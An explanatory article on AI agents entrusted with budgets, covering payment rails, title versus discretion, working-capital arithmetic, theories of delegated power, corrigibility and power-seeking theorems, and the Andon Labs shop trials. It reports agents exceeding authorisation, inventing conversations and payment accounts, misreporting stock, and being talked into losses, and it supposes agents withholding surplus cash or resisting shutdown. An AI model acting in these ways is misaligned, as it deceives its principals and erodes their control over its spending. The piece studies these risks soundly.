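# Operating budgets and working capital entrusted to AI agents

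## What does an AI agent control when it is given a budget?

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. Some agents now spend money belonging to the people or companies they work for. In April 2026, Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems by having them run small businesses, opened a shop called Andon Market and put an agent named Luna in charge. According to Moneywise's *‘It feels dystopian’*, Luna got a $100,000 budget, a credit card and an instruction to turn a profit. Luna chose the stock (candles, board games, books on machine intelligence), set the prices, and interviewed and hired two people to staff the shop.

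Andon Labs signed the lease, however, and its staff still approve significant purchases. It also legally employs the two workers, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. Luna directs the shop, but Andon Labs owns it and is responsible for it. The company is therefore Luna's *principal*, the person or organisation for whom an agent acts and whose money it uses. Human shop managers and purchasing officers work under much the same arrangement, but unlike Luna, they draw a salary and can own property.

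### How an agent spends money

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to carry out actions. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, recorded a definition of agents from Hannah Moran of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, as "models using tools in a loop". A tool is a function, such as searching the web, sending an email or making a payment, that other software runs when the model calls it. To use one, the model writes a *tool call*, a short structured message that names the function and gives the details. For a payment, these might be the supplier, the amount and the order. The surrounding software reads the message, runs the function or rejects the call, and returns the result to the model as text. The model then produces its next step.

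Stripe's guide *Issuing for agents* describes how an AI agent can spend money with a bank card, and lists buying stock to resell among the common uses. The business first creates a virtual card, which has a number but no physical card, and sets rules for it, such as limits of $100 per purchase and $1,000 a month. The agent enters the number at a seller's checkout. Before the charge goes through, Stripe sends the business's software the seller's name, the amount and any notes attached to the card, such as which order the purchase is for. The software has two seconds by default to approve or decline the charge. If it doesn't respond in time, Stripe decides based on the card's rules. The payment usually becomes final a day or two later.

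The model's request is therefore only the first of several steps, and the business, card issuer or bank can stop the payment at a later one. Sometimes the bank refuses even when the principal is willing. In November, the payments-industry news outlet PYMNTS reported in *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) that JPMorgan Chase was blocking agents from shopping with its customers' credit cards when the customers had given the agent their card.

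Payments on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, need no bank. The network moves the money whenever a payment order carries a valid signature, and anyone who knows the account's *private key*, a secret number, can produce that signature. Some products combine card and blockchain payments. The Paypers' *MoonPay launches virtual Mastercard card for AI agents and stablecoin payments* describes a card that uses a program on the blockchain to draw on the user's balance of stablecoins (tokens designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar) at the moment of purchase. The user keeps custody of the wallet and can revoke permission for these withdrawals at any time.

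### Owning money and directing it

*Title* is legal ownership of money or goods, as distinct from the ability to direct their use. *Discretion* is the range of choices an agent can make without asking anyone. People conflate the two in everyday speech, and so do agents. In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna's voice interface first said "I own and operate Andon Market", then a few questions later described the shop as "fully owned by Andon Labs Inc." The second answer is correct about title, while the first makes sense only as a loose description of discretion. Developers sometimes introduce this confusion. For example, the prompt in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an earlier shop experiment with Andon Labs, described the model as the owner of a vending machine.

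An *operating budget* is money an agent may spend on a task within a period. The size of the budget does not determine how much discretion the agent has. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) describes a company that approves the renewal of a contract with a named supplier. The agent finds a cheaper quote from a different seller and pays that instead. The purchase is within the card's limit and saves money, but nobody authorised it. Software can easily check the amount spent, but it is much harder to check whether the spending fits the purpose of the budget unless the principal has written that purpose into the rules, as the notes on a Stripe card allow.

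A budget doesn't have to put any money in the agent's possession. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that agents need permission to spend and may not need money at all. Under the arrangement it describes, the company's treasury keeps the cash in one place, and the agent receives authority to create obligations that the treasury then pays. The difference matters mainly when the principal changes its mind. A principal that has transferred money to an account the agent operates must get it back, while one that has only granted permission can withdraw it and leave the agent with no balance.

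In accounting, *retained earnings* are profits left in a business instead of being paid out to its owners. They still belong to the owners. If Andon Labs leaves a year's profit in the shop's account, the agent has more to spend, but Andon Labs still owns all the money.

### The trading cycle

A shop needs money up front because it usually pays for stock before customers pay for the goods. Accountants call the money tied up this way *working capital* and calculate it as current assets minus current liabilities. Current assets are cash and whatever the business expects to turn into cash within about a year, mainly stock and unpaid customer bills. Current liabilities are debts due within the same period. A shop with $300 in the bank, $400 of stock and a $200 bill from a supplier has working capital of $500.

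A *float* is a sum that an agent spends on stock and refills from sales. Suppose a principal gives an agent a float of $500, and the agent spends it all on stock on the first day. The goods take eight days to sell on average, and the customers' card payments take two more days to reach the account. After about ten days the $500 is back, with some profit, and the agent can buy again. The principal owns the cash and the stock throughout, but the agent chooses what to buy and what price to sell it at.

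The length of this round is the *cash conversion cycle*, the number of days between paying for stock and collecting cash for it:

cash conversion cycle = days in stock + days until customers pay − days of credit from suppliers

A business estimates each term from its accounts. Days in stock, for example, is the average value of the stock divided by the cost of the goods sold per day. If the shop holds $400 of stock and each day sells goods that cost it $50, the stock lasts eight days. If card payments take two days to arrive and the supplier requires cash on delivery, the cycle is 8 + 2 − 0 = 10 days.

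A $500 float that turns over every ten days completes 36 full cycles in a year, so it can pay for $18,000 of purchases. The return depends on the mark-up. Luna told Sherwood News that the shop's tungsten cube cost $162 and was priced at $225. At that mark-up, the $18,000 of stock would sell for $25,000, leaving $7,000 for rent, wages and profit.

The sum assumes that everything sells for at least what it cost and that the principal takes out any surplus after each cycle. If the surplus stayed in, the float would grow. An agent that lost a tenth of its money each cycle could buy only about $4,900 of stock over the same 36 cycles and would finish the year with $11.

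An operating budget of $500 a month without sales pays for $6,000 of purchases a year, and then the principal has to provide new money. The trading agent directs three times as much without needing any more. The most an agent could lose or divert at any one moment is its balance, which for the trading agent is the $500 plus any profit the principal has not yet collected. An agent's influence on suppliers and customers depends instead on how much it spends over the year.

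Supplier credit lets an agent handle the same flow with a smaller float. If the supplier in the example allowed 30 days to pay, the cycle would be 8 + 2 − 30 = −20 days. The shop would collect its customers' money 20 days before its own bill fell due, so the agent could trade with almost no float, up to the supplier's credit limit.

### A ladder of control

The arrangements now in use differ mainly in how much an agent can do before a person has to agree, and they can be roughly ranked on that basis.

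| Step | What the agent can do | Who decides | Who has title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing purchases | Compare suppliers and recommend an order | The principal | The principal |
| Buying under approval | Prepare an order and pay once a person agrees | The agent selects; the principal accepts or refuses | The principal |
| Spending freely from a float | Buy, sell and buy again | The agent, within limits the principal sets | The principal |
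| Borrowing and signing contracts | Commit the principal to pay later | The agent, at the moment of signing | The principal owns what it buys and owes the debt |
| Holding the only key to an account | Make payments that nobody else can make or stop | The agent alone | The principal may have title but cannot use the money |

More finance chiefs are willing to let AI recommend financial changes than to let it move money. In a survey in PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026), 52% said they would use autonomous AI to recommend changes to the company's cash reserves or the timing of its payments, but fewer than one in three would let it move money between budgets.

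Some agents need a person's approval for each payment, which can be as simple as a tap on a phone. In the consumer wallet introduced in Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay*, the agent files a spending request and receives a single-use card number only after the wallet's owner has reviewed it. Stripe planned to let people set limits and waive the review. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), on the second phase of the shop experiment, reports that the company gave the agent no payment interface, so a human had to make every purchase. Under either method, the person makes the final decision on each payment but sees only what the agent presents. Someone who approves one quote may not have seen the quotes the agent rejected, so an agent that chooses which quotes to present has some influence over spending even if it cannot spend money on its own.

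Company cards let AI agents buy things without a person reviewing each purchase. Mercury, a financial technology company, launched one in August 2026, and PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026) compared it to the corporate card a new employee receives. According to Mercury's *Agent cards*, the agent can fetch the card number and pay online by itself, but only a person can create a card, change its limit or unfreeze it. The company using the card is responsible for the agent's purchases, just as it is for an employee's. Once fetched, the card number is held in the agent's own software, outside Mercury's vault, but a person can still freeze the card at once. The card fully becomes a float when the shop's takings go back into the account behind it.

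Luna has different levels of control over different purchases. Luna's *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post from the shop's thirteenth day, lists orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards that no human approved beforehand, and includes the bank account among the things the agent can use. An agent's account of itself is weak evidence. Luna told NBC News why the shop stocked a certain brand of tea and then, according to Moneywise, sent an email withdrawing the answer because the shop sold no tea. But the founders also describe broad autonomy. Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, told Lichtenberg that its businesses have no human decision-makers. That claim is too strong for Luna's shop, where a person must approve significant purchases, though it may well be accurate for orders like the seafood.

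An agent can borrow money or sign a contract without paying anything at the time, so a rule that checks payments can miss these commitments. A credit card limits the risk because a person has capped how much the principal can end up owing, but a contract may have no cap. In Project Vend, two agents were ready to fix a price for onions months ahead, with one side paying the other the difference if the market moved, until an employee pointed out that US law forbids such deals. Luna's shop also sells ceramics on consignment, so the agent prices and displays pieces that the maker owns until a customer buys them.

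At every step but the last, the principal or its bank can still cut off further payments. At the last step, the agent has the only private key to a cryptocurrency wallet, and the network will process a payment only if the agent signs it, even if a court agrees that the money belongs to the principal.

If Andon Labs cancelled Luna's card and cut off its access to the bank account, Luna's purchases would stop. Orders it had already placed would still arrive, and Andon Labs would still owe for them. Suppliers and artists might keep answering Luna's emails. An agent's *exercised power* is what it can bring about with the principal's resources while the principal allows it, and even a $500 float provides a good deal of it. An agent's *retained power* is what it could still bring about after the principal withdrew permission. How much of an agent's control over money is retained power?

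## Does controlling money give power to someone who does not own it?

Lawyers and economists have long disagreed about how much power trustees, company managers and government officials gain from directing other people's money. Three answers bear on AI agents. The first is that stewards have no power of their own, because they only carry out the owner's purposes. The second is that power belongs to whoever makes the decisions, regardless of who owns the money. The third, from research on keeping AI systems under human control, is that the steward's power depends on whether the owner can take control back.

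### The agent as a steward

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that practical tasks have natural limits in scope and duration. A translation system's goal ends once it has translated the sentence it was given, however capable the system is. Drexler was responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *instrumental convergence* thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these help with almost anything. Drexler accepts this for goals of indefinite scope and duration, but argues that gathering long-term resources for a task that ends wastes effort.

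Suppose an agent has to buy 40 chairs for under $3,000 by Friday. Once it has bought them, it has no use for the leftover money. It has no rent to pay or retirement to save for, and its principal can replace it overnight with another copy of the same model. The essay *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* adds a reason to expect AI systems to lack interests of their own. Training adjusts a model to do better at tasks such as predicting text and following instructions. It does not directly favour models that preserve themselves or collect resources for themselves, whereas evolution favoured animals that did.

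Fiduciary law, which governs people who must act for someone else's benefit, holds human stewards to a similar standard. A trustee can hold legal title to a fund but must use it only for the beneficiary. In the English case of *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took the new lease himself. The court still made him hold it for the child and hand over the profits. On this view, a steward's opportunities belong to the beneficiary along with the money. The law needs strict rules because human stewards do have private uses for money. An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot owe a fiduciary duty, so any duty falls on the people or companies that run it.

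The steward argument is weaker when a task has no natural end. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking that an agent could pursue even the narrow goal of playing the best possible game of chess by turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. "Best possible" sets no point at which the agent is finished. Luna's instruction to turn a profit doesn't set one either, whereas an agent told to buy 40 chairs for under $3,000 is finished once it has bought them.

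Drexler warned about open-ended money-making. He imagined a system with internet access and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. Such a system could bet on a fall in share prices and then crash a power grid. He also thought that unconstrained profit maximisation by autonomous corporations could create enormous risks. His argument therefore applies much better to a purchasing agent with a finite order than to a trading agent that runs a float indefinitely. A principal can make it apply better to the trading agent by dividing the trading into finite tasks, such as a new budget and a modest sales target each month.

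### Discretion without title

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that ownership and control had separated in large American companies. So many people held shares that few of them could direct the business, and managers who owned little of it did so. The shareholders still owned the company, but an outsider could no longer tell from ownership who decided what it bought, built or sold.

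The economist Michael Jensen argued in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986) that managers have a reason to keep cash instead of paying it to shareholders, because payouts reduce the resources they control and therefore their power. This conflict between managers and shareholders is worst in companies with large *free cash flow*, meaning more cash than the company can invest profitably. He saw debt as one remedy, because a company must pay its lenders, while managers can cut a dividend.

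A shop run by an agent can have the same problem. Suppose it needs a float of $500 and has built up a surplus of $3,000. Until the principal collects the surplus, the agent can direct $3,500, seven times what the shop needs. Jensen makes two independent claims. The first is that uncollected cash widens what the decision-maker can do, which is true of a person or a program. The second is that managers want that wider scope for reasons such as pay and prestige. An AI agent may not have those reasons.

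Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explained how one person can control decisions that another has the right to make. *Formal authority* is the right to decide, and *real authority* is effective control over the decision. In their model, a principal hires an agent to find a project. Each project brings the principal a profit and the agent a private benefit, such as perks or better career prospects, so the two may prefer different projects. The principal learns about the projects with probability E and the agent with probability e, and each can raise their own probability by working harder.

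An informed principal picks its favourite project, whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent is informed, the principal approves the agent's recommendation, because choosing blindly could turn out much worse. If neither is informed, nothing goes ahead. The principal's expected return is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of the principal's own checking

B is the profit from the principal's favourite project, and α is the fraction of B the principal can expect from the agent's preferred project. The agent has real authority in a fraction (1 − E) × e of cases.

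Suppose a principal investigates one purchase in five (E = 0.2) and an agent knows the market nine times in ten (e = 0.9). Out of 100 decisions, the principal makes 20, the agent in effect makes 72, and 8 lapse because neither knows enough. If α is 0.8, the principal gets 77.6% of the highest possible profit before the cost of checking. If it stopped checking, it would still get 72%.

The principal gains an average of (1 − eα) × B, or 28% of B in this example, from each additional purchase it investigates. As the agent becomes better informed and its choices come closer to what the principal wants, eα approaches 1 and the gain approaches zero. A sensible principal will therefore check a reliable agent less, and the agent's real authority will grow without anyone deciding to increase it.

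Aghion and Tirole show that an agent's real authority also grows when the principal oversees too many activities or when decisions are urgent. Both conditions are common with AI agents. One person can supervise dozens of them, and the card system described earlier gives the business's software only two seconds to approve a payment. In the model, a principal may also delegate to encourage initiative, because a human agent who expects the principal to overrule him has less reason to investigate. This argument for delegating does not carry over to AI agents. The principal pays for the computing an AI agent uses, but as far as anyone knows the work is no burden to the agent. The principal can therefore check its work more often without worrying that it will put in less effort.

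An agent with only real authority still depends on the principal's choice not to intervene, because, as Aghion and Tirole point out, the principal can always reverse a subordinate's decision. Intervening was harder for the shareholders Berle and Means described, since thousands of them had to act together to remove a manager. An AI agent usually has one principal, which can stop it within hours.

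### Access and bargaining power

Some people are so hard to replace that an owner's right to dismiss them is of little use. In *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998), the economists Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales offer a theory of how this happens. They argue that a company can give people power by regulating their access to its critical resources, such as a machine, an idea or a set of customers, and that this can work better than giving them ownership. Their later paper, *The Firm as a Dedicated Hierarchy* (2000), defines access as "the ability to use, or work with, the critical resource".

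Someone with access to a resource can *specialise*, which means learning how to be productive with that particular resource. Contracts never cover every situation, so the worker and the owner have to keep bargaining. The specialised worker can threaten to leave, in which case the owner would have to rely on someone less productive. Other people may also have specialised by getting used to working with the worker. The owner therefore has to take the worker's wishes into account, even though the worker owns nothing.

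*The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, by Rajan and Zingales, describes how institutional investors in the advertising agency Saatchi & Saatchi disliked the agency's direction and tried to discipline its chairman, Maurice Saatchi, by cutting his pay. He left, and many senior executives and some important clients went with him. The shareholders still owned the agency, but it had lost a sizeable part of its business.

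*The Firm as a Dedicated Hierarchy* includes an example about a watchmaker who has a better way of making watches and wants to employ two people, Ram and Pietro. Each of the three can produce one unit with her method. Anyone who has worked directly with her can copy the method imperfectly and produce 0.75 units. The town has room for only one workshop, so the team that produces more drives out the other.

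If both employees report to the watchmaker, neither can profit by stealing the method. An employee who stole it and worked alone would produce 0.75, while the watchmaker would produce at least 1, so the employee would lose to the watchmaker. Each employee does better to stay and keep half of what he produces.

Now suppose Ram reports to Pietro and has learned to work only with him. If Pietro stays loyal, he earns 0.5 from his own work and 0.25 from Ram's, a total of 0.75. If he leaves, Ram has to follow. Together they produce 1.5 against the watchmaker's 1, and Pietro keeps 1.125 after paying Ram 0.375, so he leaves. The watchmaker gave him no property, only a close view of her method and a position between her and another worker. If he could copy less than half of her output, he would lose the competition and prefer to stay.

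### Whether the theory fits an AI agent

An agent that runs a shop has access to the supplier list, the sales records and perhaps the bank account, and over several months it learns which suppliers deliver late and which goods sell. A person who leaves a job takes such knowledge with them, but an AI agent usually stores it in notes and records outside the model, and a principal that holds those files can give them to a replacement.

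An agent has much less bargaining power if its replacement can read its notes. Suppose a shop makes $10,000 a year with its current agent and would make $7,000 with a replacement that had to learn everything again. The shop would put up with almost $3,000 worth of unwanted decisions a year before it switched. If the replacement can read the old agent's notes and would make the shop $9,900, the shop will put up with only $100 worth. The agent's files therefore matter more to its bargaining power than the size of its budget, and a principal that cannot read or export them has a problem even if the budget is small.

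An AI agent is also less able to threaten to leave. Maurice Saatchi could leave and find work elsewhere, but an AI agent runs on computers that its principal or a supplier pays for, and it needs somewhere else to run before it can compete with anyone. It could refuse tasks or do them badly, but a principal that noticed could replace it. The workers at Andon Market are in a position somewhat like Ram's, since Luna directs the shop, but Andon Labs employs them and decides whether Luna runs.

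In the theory, the specialised worker is rewarded with a share of the output. An unpaid agent cannot take a share, but it could still gain more discretion, because a principal afraid of losing a good agent may agree to a larger float or fewer approvals. The agent would then gain exercised power without making a threat.

Rajan and Zingales also explain why an owner would give employees power, but their explanation largely fails for AI. Specialising takes time and effort. In a second version of the watchmaker example, it costs an employee 1.01 over a working life of two periods, while an employee who reports directly to the watchmaker earns only 0.5 in each. Nobody would specialise for that, so she has to offer Pietro a senior position later, or a chance to buy the business. An AI agent bears no such cost, so its principal can keep every agent reporting directly without promising them anything.

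A principal that replaces one copy of a model with another gets the same habits. If the model is too willing to grant discounts, for example, the new copy probably will be too, and only a different model or better instructions will help. The model's developer is also much harder to replace than any single copy. A shop that has built its procedures around one model has specialised to that developer, and the developer, unlike the agent, can charge for this dependence. The bargaining power that Rajan and Zingales describe may therefore go mostly to AI companies.

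### Control that can be withdrawn

In *Corrigibility* (2017), the AI researcher Paul Christiano listed what he would like AI systems to help him do, including "acquire resources and remain in effective control of them". An agent is *corrigible* in his broad sense if it helps people correct its mistakes, stay informed about its behaviour and keep control.

On this view, the amount of money an agent directs matters little as long as the owner can get it back. A fund manager who invests a billion dollars and returns it on request has less of the worrying kind of power than a treasurer with $10,000 in an account that nobody else can open. "Effective" control also means more than legal title. A principal can't recover money from an account it doesn't know about, which is one reason Christiano put staying informed on the same list.

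The agent's reason for returning the money also matters. Suppose a principal asks for $1,000 back the day before a sale at which the agent expects to double it. Christiano favours *act-based* agents, which follow the overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference that the agent stop when told. Such an agent returns the money because the principal wants it now. An agent that obeys only because obedience usually serves the principal's long-term interests could delay, confident that the sale will leave the principal better off. Christiano warned that under this second design, a slight error about the principal's values could make the agent and the principal adversaries.

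Christiano expects smarter agents to be better at predicting that people want a machine to stop when they press the off button, which is much easier than predicting their long-term interests. He also argues that a roughly corrigible agent would help its overseers find and fix its remaining faults. He calls the argument informal and accepts that an agent that has learned to be corrigible could still fail in unfamiliar situations.

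Later work made parts of the idea more precise. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) formally defines one form of corrigibility, called shutdown instructability, and proves that it implies appropriate shutdown behaviour and preserves human autonomy. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes how to convert nearly any goal into one that leads an agent to accept changes and shutdown without making it worse at its task. The method uses the rewards the agent predicts it would get if it could prevent changes to its goal without giving anything up. The aim is to leave the agent with nothing to gain by actually preventing them.

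A reader of Christiano's essay objected that if people can always override an AI, the AI's commitments are no more reliable than the people behind it. This matters in commerce because a supplier that delivers today for payment next month wants a promise the buyer cannot cancel. A reply in the same discussion said that a person can make the binding commitment and then delegate the work to a corrigible AI. Companies already do something similar when they sign a supply contract and let staff place orders under it. The principal can dismiss the agent at any time, but under agency law the principal may still owe for what the agent ordered.

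The Saatchi case shows a more serious weakness, which is that stopping an agent can badly hurt the principal. The investors were able to act against the chairman, but they lost much of the agency as a result. A principal that would lose half its sales by stopping its agent may never do so, even if it could stop the agent tomorrow. This dependence is not strictly retained power, because the agent may be able to do nothing once it has been stopped, but it protects the agent's exercised power by making the principal less likely to withdraw it.

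### Measuring what an agent can do

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described power as roughly the type of thing that helps many different agents pursue many different objectives in a given environment. Money fits this description well, since a buyer of chairs and a buyer of advertising can both use it. Carlsmith was asking whether advanced AI systems that plan and understand the world might permanently disempower humanity, but one of his distinctions applies at any scale, including a shop's budget. An AI system that doesn't try to gain or keep power can still do harm, but only as much as its existing power allows, and it won't work against the people who try to stop it.

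Alexander Turner and colleagues turned this idea into a formula in 2021. They model the world as a set of states, and an agent moves from state to state and collects a reward in each. The rewards stand for the agent's goal. To measure the power of a state, they ask how well an agent starting there could do under many different goals, and take the average. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, gives the definition as

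Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average over goals R of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the total reward under goal R if the agent starts in state s and acts as well as it can. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and values near 1 describe a patient agent. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because power concerns only what the agent can still bring about. The factor at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If an agent could collect a reward of 1 at every step from the next step on, whatever its goal, its power would be 1.

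An agent might have any one of four equally likely goals, which cost $50, $200, $800 and $5,000 to achieve. Achieving its goal gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and failing gives 0. With a budget of $1,000, the agent could achieve any one of the first three, so its power is 0.75. Those three together cost $1,050, which is over budget, but this doesn't reduce its power because the formula considers one goal at a time.

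The principal then withdraws the budget. If the agent has nothing else, it can achieve none of the goals and its power is 0. If a $250 credit line survives, the agent can still achieve the $50 goal or the $200 goal, and its power is 0.5. (Whether agents can actually obtain credit is a separate question.)

| Situation | Money the agent can direct | Goals within reach, taken singly | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
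| The principal allows spending | $1,000 | $50, $200, $800 | 0.75 |
| The principal has withdrawn the budget | $0 | None | 0 |
| The principal has withdrawn the budget, but a credit line survives | $250 | $50, $200 | 0.5 |

The first row of the table measures the power an agent exercises, and the other two measure the power it keeps. Economists who stress discretion are right about the first row, where the agent can do a great deal without owning anything. The steward view is right about the second row, where the agent's control ends with its permission. Christiano's concern is preventing the outcome in the third row.

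The $250 credit line is only a quarter of the original budget, but it preserves two-thirds of the agent's power because the cheap goals need so little money. This result depends on counting all goals equally. If the reward for each goal were proportional to its cost, the credit line would preserve about 24% of the agent's power. A principal judging whether a leftover sum is dangerous therefore has to consider what someone could do with it, since the amount alone is a poor guide.

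Restrictions on spending have a similar effect. Suppose the $800 goal is an advertising campaign and the agent's card works only at office suppliers, which sell what the two cheapest goals require. The agent's exercised power falls to 0.5 even though its budget is still $1,000. If the principal cancelled the card, a credit line without that restriction would give the agent the same score.

An agent that can trade may also reach more expensive goals later. If it made 10% on its money at each step, $1,000 would grow to just over $5,000 in 17 steps. The fourth goal would then add γ¹⁷ / 4 to its power. For an impatient agent with γ = 0.9, power rises only from 0.75 to 0.79, but with γ = 0.99 it rises to 0.96. Even a small amount of capital left after a withdrawal could grow in this way. If the lender kept the surviving credit line open and the agent made the same 10% after interest, the agent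 could afford the $800 goal after 13 steps.

The measure describes an agent's position but not its likely behavior, so a faithful agent and a dishonest one that each control $1,000 get the same score. V(s) also assumes that the agent always makes the best choice, so a shop agent that overpays for stock has less power in practice than the formula assigns it.

### Whether an agent would try to keep the money

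Turner and colleagues used their measure to prove theorems about behaviour. One theorem is roughly that if the outcomes an agent can reach from one state include a copy of everything it can reach from another, the first state has at least as much power under most goals. "Most" here means that, for any set of beliefs about the rewards, at least as many ways of reshuffling those rewards among the states favour the first state as favour the second. Another theorem shows that moving towards more options is usually optimal, in the same sense.

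An agent with $1,000 can leave the money unspent and be no worse off than an agent with nothing, so under most goals the money adds options. Shutdown leaves an agent in a single state forever, so the best plan under most goals avoids it. Turner and colleagues conjectured from this that agents that care about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad replies that such results show much less than people have concluded from them. He separates three claims: that power may help with many goals, that agents may pursue it, and that they may pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Proving that power is useful to an agent doesn't show whether the agent has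 other values that would limit how it pursues power.

Thorstad also objects to counting possible goals as though nobody chose among them. Someone who meets an old lady could help, insult, mug or murder her. Most ways of reshuffling the correct moral values of these acts would rank another act above helping, but that is no reason to expect an ordinary person to harm her. Developers likewise choose what to train for, so a count of all possible rewards shows only what would happen if they used no judgment.

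One of his examples replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that the agent will choose to go there under most goals. If defenders of the theorems accept this, developers have an easy way to retire their agents. Defenders could instead reply that a clever agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same. But then the number of states was never a good guide to behaviour, and the argument about shutdown, which also relies on that number, loses its support.

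Thorstad makes a similar criticism of an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, which deals with resources directly. The model divides the universe into regions, and an agent moves resources between them. The agent strips a region it doesn't care about of its resources whenever this yields a net gain it can use elsewhere. It also strips a region it cares about if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there. A principal's bank account could be one of these regions. Thorstad objects that the designers decide how much the agent cares about each region, so they can give a high weight to the one with people in it.

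These objections are convincing against the claim that almost any advanced AI system would seek power on a catastrophic scale, but entrusted money raises a much smaller question. To hold on to $3,000 that its principal wants back, an agent only has to pursue money to some degree. Thorstad grants that it would be unsurprising if AI agents tried to put themselves in a better position to achieve their goals. He also cites work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, which finds that agents may tend to preserve their options even if we assume little about their designers.

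The objection about designers is also weaker here, because people who build trading agents often choose goals that money helps achieve. Suppose a principal tells an agent to make as much profit as possible by December, and in June asks for the $3,000 surplus. With less money to trade, the agent will probably make less profit, so it has a reason to delay the payment or understate the surplus, even though it has no private use for the money. This is the conflict Jensen described between managers and shareholders, except that the agent gains no salary or prestige. The steward argument therefore requires both that the agent has no private interests and that its task doesn't reward it for holding on to cash.

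Turner and Prasad Tadepalli gave a more general reply in a 2022 paper that Thorstad quotes. They suggested that different training rewards would probably give an agent different internal goals, and that under most settings of those rewards, training would produce agents that tend to seek power. They described this as speculation, and Thorstad is right that it goes well beyond the theorems. It also leaves open how strongly an agent would pursue power when its instructions tell it to return the money.

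The profit example has a fairly simple remedy of the kind Thorstad means when he asks whether developers could easily fix a threat. The principal could score the agent on its return per dollar, so handing over the surplus would not lower its score. But the agent would then have a reason to turn down purchases that earn a smaller but still worthwhile return. The principal could instead credit the agent with the shop's usual profit on every dollar it has handed over. That removes the penalty for paying out but requires a good estimate of the usual profit. Both remedies require the principal to notice the incentive first.

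## What happened when language models ran real shops?

Agents that have run real shops have mostly failed to hold on to their cash, even when told to make a profit. They gave discounts to people who asked, sold goods below cost and bought supplies that nobody could use. The best-documented trials come from Andon Labs, which began with a fridge in an office and moved on to a boutique, a café and online businesses.

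| Business | Money given | What the agent decided | What people kept control of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office shop, first phase (2025) | A starting balance | Stock, prices, discounts | Supply and restocking | Loss |
| Office shops, second phase (2025) | A running balance | Stock, prices, refunds, store credit | Every payment to a supplier | Mostly profitable weeks |
| Andon Market, San Francisco (from April 2026) | $100,000 | Stock, prices, whom to hire | The lease, significant purchases, legal employment | Still losing money in September 2026 |
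| Café, Stockholm (from April 2026) | About $21,000 | Suppliers, orders, whom to hire | The lease, the till, technical work | Still unprofitable in November 2026 |
| Fifteen online businesses (late 2026) | $1,000 each | What to sell, prices, advertising | The rules of the test | All lost money |

The companies that put up the money bore the losses, because an agent that owns nothing has nothing to lose.

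### The office shop

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an AI agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic reports that Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Claudius was told in its instructions that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

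Claudius could pick almost any product, but it could buy only from Andon Labs, one of the companies testing it. Its email tool for writing to wholesalers couldn't send real emails. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius, and its staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. At one point Claudius invented a conversation with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service, which it had no means of hiring.

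Claudius was good at tracking down unusual products. When asked for Chocomel, a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch goods. But it missed easy profits. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind, though the six-pack cost $15 online. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. For a while it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

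The shop's value fell most sharply when Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. One employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others followed. Claudius had been quoting prices without checking its costs. Employees also persuaded it to give them discount codes, used those codes to negotiate earlier quotes down, and got some items free, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube.

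A 25% discount is enough to wipe out an ordinary mark-up. If Claudius paid $10 for an item and priced it at $12, a customer with the discount would pay $9. One employee asked why Claudius gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius praised the point and announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

Customers had no authority over prices, but they could get the model to change them by asking. Anthropic suspected that training the model as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to agree. The companies behind the experiment covered the losses, while Anthropic's own employees got the cubes cheaply.

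### Promises larger than the float

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, run by agents using six different models. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) gives their total sales as more than $14,000. None of the machines had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs staff regularly stepped in to help.

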